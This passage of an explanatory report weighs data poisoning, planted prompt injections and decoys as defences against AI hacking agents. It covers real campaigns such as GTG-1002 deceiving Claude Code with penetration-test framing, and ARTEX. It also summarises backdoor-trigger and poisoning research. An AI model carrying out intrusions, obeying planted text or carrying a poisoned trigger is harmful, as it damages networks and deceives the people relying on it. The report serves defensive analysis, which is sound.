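# Data poisoning as a defence against AI hacking agents, and whether it could deter a capable one

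## What AI hacking agents are and where poison could reach them

An AI hacking agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and carries out the steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human help. Such agents moved from research prototypes to real break-ins during 2025 and 2026, and some defenders now propose to fight them with bad data, an approach called data poisoning. It takes two forms. Training-data poisoning places corrupted material where somebody will use it to train a model, which changes the model. Environment poisoning places false or disruptive content inside a network, where an agent will read it during an attack, and leaves the model unchanged.

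### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Early tools for AI-assisted hacking came out of penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak spots. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 81 papers, describes one such tool, PentestGPT, in which the model suggested what to try and a human typed the commands and reported the results back. Agents run the commands and read the results themselves. The survey attributes this change to giving models tools they could call, feedback from the system under attack, and a memory that lasts.

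The loop starts when the operator, the person or group that launches the agent, enters a target and a goal. The software around the model, usually called the harness, puts that text into the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input for its next output. The model writes a short plan and a command, such as a scan of the services that a server offers. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context. The model reads the longer context, revises the plan and issues another command.

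A little notation helps to keep the parts separate. Write θ for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), *c* for the context, *a* for the command and *o* for the output that comes back. Each turn is then

*a* = M(*c*; θ), followed by *c* ← *c* + *a* + *o*,

where M is the model and the plus sign means "add this text to the end". Almost everything the agent learns about a particular network during an attack arrives through *o*. Contexts have a limited size and intrusions can last for days, so harnesses also save notes and load them again later. An output from Monday can be back in the context on Thursday.

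Working systems usually divide tasks among several copies of a model. The best-known example is ARTEX, an open-source agent published by a Chinese developer in July 2026. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a planner agent picks the next step, worker agents run ordinary security tools, and every result goes into a shared graph of machines and findings. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists the outside models it can use, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. An operator whose model has been corrupted can therefore switch to another. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated, partly because they showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the job as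 penetration testing.

### Agents in real intrusions

The first well-documented campaign dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, citing the volume of requests and their pace of several operations per second.

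Humans still chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes on review. The operators also deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. This matters for deterrence because a model whose context describes a routine, authorised test has no information about the risks of the crime its operator is committing.

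Claude was also unreliable. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. In a report on how to detect hacking agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) think this weakness is fading quickly. They cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In 2025, AI-written reports of invented bugs plagued projects like it, but by 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI arrived. This is limited evidence, because finding bugs in open-source code is a different task from judging whether a password in a stranger's network is genuine.

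Laboratory tests show what models can do without a human approving their steps. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete all 32 steps of a simulated intrusion, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The institute stressed that the result holds for small, weakly defended networks. Still, models have improved quickly since 2023, when the institute found that they could barely manage apprentice-level security tasks. By 2026 they completed nearly all of those tasks, and up to 73% of tasks that normally require about ten years of experience.

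ARTEX then made this kind of automation available to many more people. In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government. The group used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computer systems. An attacker who breaches such a supplier can gain its access to customers' systems. The FBI says more than 2,250 customer environments were within reach.

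Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports Microsoft's account that the group went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours in several cases, though most of its targeting failed. The ConnectWise incident involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failed log-ons on 11 October alone, and nearly 98% of the activity ended in a locked account. An attacker who can absorb that many failures in a day loses very little from each one. To deter such an attacker, poison has to set them back much more than a lockout does.

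The developer withdrew the code on 8 October 2026, after attacks on South Korean financial firms had exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, but copies and a commercial version remained available. In *Agentic Attacks* (2026), McCarthy and Ramati of the cloud-security company Wiz counted twenty more related incidents that vendors had disclosed in the three weeks or so before 23 November. They warn against treating ARTEX activity as a single campaign, because many unrelated operators run the tool and other frameworks of similar design are also in use. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published two days later, names six groups that have abused ARTEX. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, notes that the list includes state-backed groups from China and North Korea, and that press reports the day before had alleged that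 ARTEX was used against the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies.

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. It runs existing tools, tries many variations at machine speed and by default does nothing to hide. This makes it persistent but noisy. It also reads much of the material that defenders expose to it.

### Where a defender's data can get in

A defender cannot directly control *a*, the commands the agent issues. Poison could enter through θ, which someone has to influence before the attack, or through *o*, which the defender's own machines produce during the attack.

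Pretraining is the earliest stage at which poison could reach an agent. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page or a vulnerability report may contribute to what the model learns. Security writing already appears to shape how agents behave, though nobody planned it. In *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026), Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security firm Horizon3, says models tend to open files of fake log-in details because they learned from similar files in public training data. This is a vendor's explanation, and the article reports no experiment to support it. The survey by He and colleagues includes firmer evidence, from a benchmark built on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden string. The benchmark's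 makers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success rates dropped by 29% after they removed them.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on specialised material, offers a narrower opening for poison. The amount of material can be small. The survey describes Cipher, whose developers fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on 300 write-ups from the practice site Hack The Box and found that it matched a general model ten times as large. Three false write-ups would have made up 1% of that material. Newer systems rely less on reading and more on practice, in which the model attempts contest problems and a program rewards it for finding the right answer. Planted documents would do little to affect this training, so the poison would have to be in the practice targets or in the program that gives the reward.

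Past attacks are a third source of training data, since an operator can keep transcripts of real intrusions and train the next version of an agent on them. One system in the survey, which uses reinforcement learning without a language model, already draws on a history of earlier decisions. He and colleagues also list the shortage of good training data among the field's main open problems, which gives operators a reason to save whatever their attacks produce. If a defender fed the agent false results during those attacks, the falsehoods could pass into the new weights, turning environment poisoning into training-data poisoning.

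Stored memory affects later behaviour without any training. GTG-1002's harness had Claude keep structured notes on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. According to Anthropic, these notes let the campaign resume after interruptions and pass from one operator to another. ARTEX's shared graph has a similar function. A false entry in such a store can mislead other workers, later sessions and human colleagues who never saw where it came from. But it is easier to remove than a change in the weights, since the operator can delete the notes and start again.

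Defenders have the most opportunity to plant poison in the text that an agent reads during an attack. IntelFusions reports that within minutes of first contact, ARTEX was downloading the scripts, configuration files and interface documentation of the applications it had found. GTG-1002's agents searched configurations and databases for credentials. The defender owns all of this material and can add to it at will.

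Many of the things defenders add are decoys, which are fake resources with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches one has either made a mistake or means harm. A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a server set up only to attract intruders, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose building honeypots specifically for autonomous attackers. A honeytoken, or canary, is a fake credential or file that raises an alert when someone uses or opens it. Companies that sell canaries already test them against ARTEX, as in Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. A simple decoy may only raise an alert. A decoy counts as poison here when its contents are meant to mislead the agent or disrupt its work.

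Prompt injection, by contrast, is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the harness adds command output to the same context that holds the operator's orders, and the model processes both as text. A file on the network can therefore redirect the agent that opens it. Security researchers mostly worry about criminals doing this to ordinary users' AI assistants, but on a network under attack, the defender plants the text to redirect the attacker's agent.

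These routes differ in whom they affect. Poison in a widely used model's training data would affect everyone who relies on that model, including people who use it to protect networks, and it would miss an attacker who used a different model. Planted text can affect whichever model the attacker has chosen, provided the model is susceptible to it, and it takes effect as soon as the agent reads it. But it protects only the network where it is planted, and an employee's AI assistant may also read it.

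Suppose an agent follows a fake password to an empty server, loses an hour and sets off an alarm. The poison has made the agent worse at attacking, but it has not changed the agent's or its operator's decision to attack, and the same agent may start on the next network a minute later. To be deterred, the agent or its operator would have to expect poison in advance and leave the network alone because of it. We therefore need evidence on two separate questions: whether poison makes hacking agents worse at attacking, and whether it would make them choose not to attack.

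## How deterring an attacker differs from weakening or detecting it

Glenn Snyder, a political scientist who wrote about nuclear weapons around 1960, held that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Yamashita builds on this distinction in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describing deterrence as psychological and defence as mainly physical. For example, a strong lock stops a burglar who tries the door, but it deters a burglar only if he has heard about it and stays at home.

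Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) applies deterrence to computer networks. Nye defines deterring someone as making them believe that they will lose more from an action than they can expect to gain. Because deterrence depends on belief, a rumour of poisoned data may protect a network that contains none.

### A case of each

Nye's example of successful deterrence comes from the Second World War. Hitler did not use chemical weapons against Britain or the United States, which could have retaliated, and President Roosevelt had declared that his country would use them only if its enemies did so first. Japan used chemical weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians, who had no such protection. The threat of retaliation affected Germany's decision but left it able to use its weapons.

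Stuxnet is an example of degradation, which means reducing an opponent's performance. This malicious program, which many people attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's uranium enrichment. It worked without Iran's knowledge and did not depend on Iran choosing to hold back. Some analysts believe Iran retaliated in 2012 and 2013 with attacks that disrupted American banks, so weakening an opponent may even provoke it.

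Detection can leave an attacker's abilities and intentions unchanged. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, the security practitioner obormot notes that honeytokens cause few false alarms and don't require the defender to define normal agent behaviour. Thinkst, which sells decoys, describes a more interactive one in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026). Its Agent Provocateur module asks a connecting agent many questions and gives enough feedback to keep it engaged. The defender receives an alert and whatever the agent reveals in its answers. Thinkst is also working on ways to keep the agent too busy to pursue its original goal, which would weaken the attacker as well as detect it. But an operator who had never heard of the module would have no reason to avoid the network.

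Detection can still lead to losses that deter attackers. Nye mentions a punishment that works even when nobody knows who the attacker is. The victim publishes the attacker's code, software makers fix the flaw it exploits, and the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive. This threat would worry a spy agency with a stock of secret flaws much more than it would worry someone running ARTEX, in which Microsoft found no new techniques. Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide defence into four layers, called Delay, Defend, Detect and Disrupt. They place inflicting losses on attackers under Disrupt, and treat detection as a prerequisite for disruption. Deterrence is not a separate layer, although losses inflicted on one attacker could deter others who hear about them.

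The three effects also call for different experiments. To measure degradation, a researcher can run the same agent on a clean network and a poisoned one and compare the results. To measure deterrence, the researcher has to keep the network the same, vary what the agent or its operator knows about poison, and count how often an attack begins. Field evidence is harder to interpret, because an attack that never happened leaves few traces. Nye warns that crediting deterrence in a particular case requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened otherwise. An agent may stop halfway because it followed a planted instruction, or because the planted text triggered its safety training. The agent has not weighed whether the attack was worth continuing in either case, so this report counts both as degradation.

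### Denial and punishment

Snyder divided deterrence into denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, and punishment, which threatens to make the attacker suffer for it afterwards. Yamashita describes punishment as generally unlikely but very damaging, and denial as likely but less damaging. The damage from denial is also easier for an attacker to calculate.

During the Cold War, punishment received most of the attention because nobody could mount an effective defence against a nuclear attack. Computer networks have revived interest in denial, since a good defence works against anyone, while threats of punishment are weaker when defenders do not know who attacked them. Nye's account of denial includes using up an attacker's time and resources, which makes the attack less worthwhile. Most environment poisoning is denial of this kind.

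Poisoned data could also lead to punishment. An operator that sells false stolen records may lose customers, and one that a decoy helps identify may face arrest or sanctions. Snyder conceded that the line between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment is not absolutely sharp. An hour spent on a false lead, for example, both frustrates the attack and wastes the attacker's resources.

Poison makes a better threat than most in one respect, because the defender commits to it before the attack. The economist Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat has to be credible, and that it is less credible when carrying it out would also hurt the person who made it. One remedy is to give up the choice in advance, like a driver who speeds up until it is too late to stop. A defender who plants poison does something similar, since the poison takes effect when the agent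 reads it and nobody has to decide to retaliate. Attackers therefore have little reason to doubt that the defender would follow through, though they may well doubt that the poison exists.

### A rule for deciding whether to attack

A simple calculation shows how much poison deterrence would need. Let *V* be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker and *c* what the attempt costs. Let *q* be the chance, in the attacker's own estimate, of hitting poison, and *L* the further loss if that happens. Assume that poison makes the attack fail completely. The attacker should go ahead only if

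(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* − *c* > 0.

The attacker collects *V* only when it avoids the poison, suffers *L* only when it does not, and pays *c* either way. Solving for *q* gives the level at which attacking stops being worthwhile:

*q*\* = (*V* − *c*) / (*V* + *L*).

Yamashita describes a closely related rule that the political scientist Alexander George devised for conflicts between states. Under George's rule, deterrence is likely to succeed when *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* and *R* are the aggressor's costs and damage, and *B* is its benefit. The two rules are the same if *c* is zero and *L* stands for *C* + *R*. Including *c* matters for hacking because every attempt uses some resources, even when nobody responds.

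Suppose that *V* is 100, *L* is 50 and *c* is 5, in any unit. The threshold is then 95/150, or about 0.63. An attacker who puts the chance of poison at 60% expects to gain 5. At 70% it expects to lose 10 and should stay away.

If *L* is zero, poison spoils the attack but does no further harm, and the threshold rises to 95/100, or 0.95. The attacker should keep going until it thinks at least 95% of such attacks will encounter poison. The Storm-0940 campaign looks much closer to this case, since it lost so little from each failed log-on.

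The rule also separates Snyder's two kinds of deterrence. Poison reduces the expected gain by *qV*, which is denial, and by a further *qL*, which is punishment. A defender who can make only 10% of attacks hit poison would have to rely almost entirely on punishment. With *V* at 100 and *c* at 5, *L* would have to be 850 to bring the threshold down to 0.10. The defender could also raise *c*. If every intruder has to work through enough useless material to raise *c* to 50, the threshold falls to 0.50 even when *L* is zero.

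The calculation so far has compared attacking with doing nothing. Schelling points out that the effect of a threat depends on what else the threatened party could do, and an attacker can usually attack someone else. Suppose another network offers an expected profit of 20. In the first example, the attacker should now switch to it once *q* passes 0.50 rather than 0.63. This helps the owner of the poisoned network at the expense of the other network's owner, and the total number of attacks may not change.

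### Five conditions

The rule assumes an attacker that forms an estimate, compares gains with losses and acts on the result. Schelling says such assumptions may be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. Poison can deter a hacking agent or its operator only if five conditions hold.

1. The attacker knows that poison may be present. The *q* in the rule is the attacker's estimate, so for an attacker that has never considered poison it is zero, whatever the network contains. The section "Whether an attacker that suspects a trap holds back" examines what happens when the attacker does know.
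2. It has something to lose from the poison. Without a loss beyond the failed attempt, the threshold in the example is 95%. "Raising the attacker's costs with false leads and counterattacks" looks at how large the losses can be.
3. It gives that loss weight even when it comes late. A buyer may discover months after the theft that the records are false, and an attacker that cares only about today's task will treat that loss as close to zero. "What it means for an agent to pursue a goal over a long horizon" takes up this condition.
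4. It acts on what it believes. A model may write that a server looks like a trap and then log in to it anyway. "Whether an attacker that suspects a trap holds back" tests this as well.
5. It cannot cheaply tell poison from truth. If a quick check exposes the fakes, the attacker can skip them and take the rest. "Whether a capable agent can tell poison from truth" deals with such checks.

Pure denial could work without the second and third conditions, but only if attackers expected poison nearly everywhere or each attempt became much more expensive. The other three conditions are needed either way.

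### Whose decision poison would have to change

So far, "the attacker" has meant one decision-maker, but the GTG-1002 campaign involved three parties: the agent (Claude Code), its operator (the spying group), and the model's developer (Anthropic, which opposed the attack). Each had different information and something different to lose.

It is unclear what the agent itself could lose. If poison ruins a session, the harness can start another copy, and the failure matters to the agent only to the extent that it sets back an aim the agent is pursuing. The agent is the party most likely to read a warning on the network, but the operator has largely written the context in which the agent reads it. If that context describes an authorised test, as GTG-1002's did, the agent would naturally report a trap to the client and carry on.

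Most of *L* falls on the operator, who pays for computing, risks exposure and suffers if the stolen material is false. But a warning inside the network may never reach the operator. The agent may leave it out of its report, and a person who spends a few minutes reviewing hours of automated work may miss it. Schelling notes that someone can avoid a threat by being unreachable, and an operator can do much the same by telling the agent to ignore signs of traps. News reports, court cases and the operator's own past failures are more likely to get through.

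Delegation also makes deterrence harder. In Schelling's account, one way to make a threat believable is to hand it to an agent who is paid to carry it out and bears none of the wider consequences. An attacker who delegates an intrusion to a model gets a similar advantage without planning to, because the model makes the detailed choices but doesn't suffer for its mistakes. The people behind an attack don't always agree either. Nye observes that different parts of one organisation can see the same risk very differently, and gives the example of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry. A hacking team rewarded for the number of break-ins may not care if some of the files are fake, while the analysts who rely on them might care a great deal.

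A model's developer usually does not decide to attack anyone, so poisoning could at most influence its other decisions, such as what material to train on or how freely to release a model. Schelling argued that threats of massive destruction may deter only if they carry an implied promise to spare an opponent who complies. Training-data poisoning faces the same difficulty, because a developer whose data is already corrupt suffers the damage whether or not anyone uses the model for hacking, and so gains nothing from restraint. To deter developers, the harm would have to depend on their choices, for instance by affecting only those who collect certain material after a public warning.

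A developer who changes course may be too late to stop its tool from being used. Copies of ARTEX stayed in use after its developer withdrew it, and so would copies of a model whose weights anyone can download. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on the operator. The agent matters mainly because it relays information to the operator and makes choices when no human is watching.

### Publicity against secrecy

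The first and fifth conditions are in tension. Schelling insists that a threat must be communicated to someone who can hear and understand it. But a trap catches more intruders when they do not expect it, and each detail a defender publishes makes the trap easier to recognise.

Armed forces have the same problem with secret weapons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. While this ability stayed secret, it was useful for fighting a war but could not discourage anyone from starting one. American leaders kept it secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did so, and the United States took years to recover even part of its advantage.

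Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent may be unable to develop countermeasures. Planted text easily meets the first condition, since a defender can replace one version with another in minutes. It is less certain to meet the second. If operators can teach their agents to filter out a whole class of planted text, announcing one example may make many others ineffective.

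Users of the forum LessWrong have discussed this dilemma in relation to AI. In a post titled *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, the user Ozyrus called for decoys aimed at AI agents that have escaped human control. One commenter objected that naming such decoys in public would be extremely counterproductive, and another pointed out that the post might end up in a rogue AI's training data. Ozyrus replied that a defender can announce that a trap exists, and even report when something has entered it, without revealing where it is or how it works. Early rogue agents that had learned about traps in training might then become too cautious and waste resources. Training data would thus deliver the threat without corrupting the model. Nobody in the discussion offers evidence that models behave this way, and a human operator could overrule an agent's caution.

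Ozyrus's compromise makes sense under the decision rule. A general announcement raises *q* for every network the attacker might consider, including those without poison, while secrecy about the details keeps checking difficult. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made a related argument about human hackers in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They hold that deception can help defenders as well as attackers, and that intruders who depend on staying hidden have to show restraint against complex targets, where a mistake could expose them. Operators of a tool as noisy as ARTEX have less reason for such restraint.

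General announcements also invite bluffing. If many organisations claim to use poison but few do, an operator that attacks thousands of networks will soon have a fair estimate of the true rate, and *q* will fall to match it. Real poison can keep the estimate up, but only if attackers eventually notice that it has harmed them. A forged file that the operator never detects may do the most damage, but it deters nobody because the operator still believes the theft succeeded.

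## Poisoning the data that attacking models are trained on

Researchers have measured in some detail how training-data poisoning affects models, but any effect on the decisions of people who build or run hacking agents is mostly inferred.

### How corrupted text changes a model

Pretraining consists of a very large number of small corrections. A training program shows the model a document, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next:

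ℓ(*d*; θ) = −Σ log *p*(token | the text before it; θ).

The sum runs over all the tokens in document *d*. After a batch of *B* documents, the program changes the weights θ a little, in the direction that lowers the average loss:

θ ← θ − η · (1/*B*) Σ ∇ℓ(*d*; θ).

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This procedure does not check whether a document is true. If a page contains the claim that a certain attack works against a certain server, the update makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it.

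A poisoned page has less effect when the training data also contains accurate pages on the same subject. Thousands of accurate documents about a popular program will push the model's weights back towards the truth. But a made-up string of characters appears nowhere else, so no other document corrects what the model learns about it. This is probably why a defender would need very different amounts of poison to lower the model's general quality, to teach it false things about security, and to plant a trigger, which is a piece of text that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears in the context.

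Lowering general quality takes the most. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupt. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, a measure that rises as predictions get worse. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ *C* · ε^*a*.

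If training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the exponent *a* would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues explain this with a model in which much of the useful information lies in rare examples, and training that keeps those examples also gives the poison more influence. The exponents in their theory are below 2, so small doses do more harm than they would if the response were smooth. But the damage depends on the poison's share of the data, and they used larger shares than researchers who plant triggers.

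In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used pairs of brands to test whether poisoned data can instil false beliefs. They mixed short texts that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, then checked which brand each model preferred on new questions. In the largest model, a 0.1% share of poison raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, and a hundredth as much raised it to 63.7%. False claims about security could presumably spread in the same way, though an agent can check a claim about an exploit by trying it, which it cannot do with a brand preference.

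### The 250-document experiment

Planting a trigger takes far less poisoned data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also tried half and twice as much text for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

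Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

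The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. A defender would need about 155,000 documents of that length to make up even 0.1% of the same training set.

The team chose gibberish because it is a very simple behaviour that they could measure without any further training. It also suits a defender, because an agent that writes nonsense cannot issue working commands. A company could scatter the trigger through its files and wait for an intruder's agent to read one of them. (Tracebit seeks a similar result with its context bombs, which rely on planted text alone.) But Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English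 to German in response to a trigger. That behaviour slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can make poisoning more effective, in experiments that tried to make models answer a user called Michael in German. A small Gemma model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German, but in one run, training on 2,500 of them mixed with 97,500 clean examples made it answer in German 92% of the time.

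Poisoning takes a minimum number of examples, though. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The hacking model Cipher was fine-tuned on only 300 write-ups, and a set that small may not hold enough poisoned examples to implant a trigger.

### What survives the rest of training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate good answers, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and finally let it practise on tasks that a program can score (reinforcement learning). In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked a trigger through all three stages. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned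 data trained the agent to download and run an outsider's program when it encountered the trigger.

The most effective trigger was ordinary text of a kind already found on the target's machines. With it, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of clean training, and on 92.7% after the last. When the trigger was a rare string that someone had to plant in text the agent would read, the figure after the last stage was 10.5%. A defender who hides a strange string in a few files should expect a result closer to the lower figure. The company's own name might be a more effective trigger, but employees' AI tools would also encounter it constantly.

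Smaller doses were much less effective. With 2,500 poisoned documents, totalling about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents totalled about 420,000 tokens and reliably made raw models produce gibberish. So 250 documents may be enough to plant a trigger but too few to make it work reliably in a finished agent. However, the two teams taught different behaviours, and gibberish may last better than a specific command.

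False beliefs faded faster. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations, the shift in the largest model fell from 19 points to 2.6, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with their best trigger, which worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

Further training by practice (reinforcement learning) can also undo much of the harm from poisoned data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, studied distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They trained a small model on corrupted worked solutions to maths problems. The corruption came from antidistillation sampling, a method that alters a model's answers to harm any model trained on them. When it reduced the answering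 model's own performance by 10% or 30%, the small model did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning it was almost as good as one that had learned from clean solutions. Only the strongest corruption, which reduced the answering model's performance by 86%, did lasting harm.

Practice removed this poison but left Hu and colleagues' trigger in place, probably because practice corrects only the behaviour it exercises. A bad step in algebra leads to a wrong answer and a lower reward. The trigger never came up in clean practice, so nothing penalised the behaviour attached to it. False knowledge about widely used software would probably disappear too, since a developer can let an agent attack copies of real programs as often as it likes. Falsehoods about systems that are hard to obtain, such as specialised industrial equipment, might last longer.

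### Getting poison into the training data

Sabotaging other people's training data first became popular among artists, for reasons unrelated to hacking. Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, alters images so that an image generator trained on them learns wrong associations. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users downloaded it 250,000 times within five days. Fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt how the generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a given prompt. Later research found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or process the images first.

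Poison Fountain, a campaign that started around the turn of 2026, does something similar with text and code. Futurism says it aims to trick tech companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, into taking in data that sabotages AI models. A source told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. Website owners who support the campaign redirect crawlers to its server, which generates a new poisoned document for each request. The campaign targets the AI industry as a whole, so it would affect hackers only through the models they share with everyone else.

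Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the server's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About two thirds contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. They also ran the output through public versions of the filters that developers use to clean training data. The filters passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text, depending on the filter. The filters rejected most of this text because of its format, and they rejected real technical documentation for the same reason. None of them checked whether a statement was true. A large company's private filters may be stricter.

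But poisoned documents have to be collected before they can pass a filter, and Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, stored only 14 Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026. That is far fewer than Souly and colleagues needed. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch. The campaign's effect on real models is also unknown, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on its output.

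Graf and colleagues estimated how likely poison is to reach training data when someone posts it as comments on other people's websites. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they planted in simulation, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so placing 250 documents would take nearly 200,000 attempts, which for a security firm would amount to running a spam campaign. Persistent publishers can still get through, though. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda.

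Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims. This makes it hard for a defender to choose which kind of poison to use, because rewriting tends to destroy the crude triggers that practice would miss, and practice can correct the false claims that survive rewriting.

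### Why public data is a poor weapon against hackers

Even if a defender gets enough poison into a web archive, it will not affect existing models, which operators can keep using.

Anyone can still poison a finished model if its weights are free to download. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned one in about an hour for less than $100. A defender could publish a sabotaged copy of a popular model and hope that criminals use it. But criminals could just as easily download the original, and the copy might mostly affect people who have nothing to do with hacking.

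A bigger problem is that defenders' models learn from the same web. An assistant that helps a programmer repair a flaw draws on the same reports as an agent that exploits it. False reports may even harm attackers less, because an agent that tries a false exploit often finds out within seconds that it doesn't work, whereas a programmer who applies a false repair may not find out until someone breaks in. Graf and colleagues also warn that poisoning is easier to aim at developers who publish their data and methods, and at models for languages with little text online. That description fits university groups and small developers better than the companies behind Claude and GPT.

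Poisoning can also mislead ordinary users. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), poisoners once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Most readers could recognise that as false, but few would notice a subtle error in advice on configuring a server.

A trigger does nothing until it appears, but everyone's copy of the model would respond to it, so it is less selective than it seems. An attacker who learned the trigger could put it into malicious software to break the AI tools that defenders use to examine that software. The trigger would be unlikely to stay secret, since it only works if defenders leave it where intruders will read it.

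### Poison that only a thief would take

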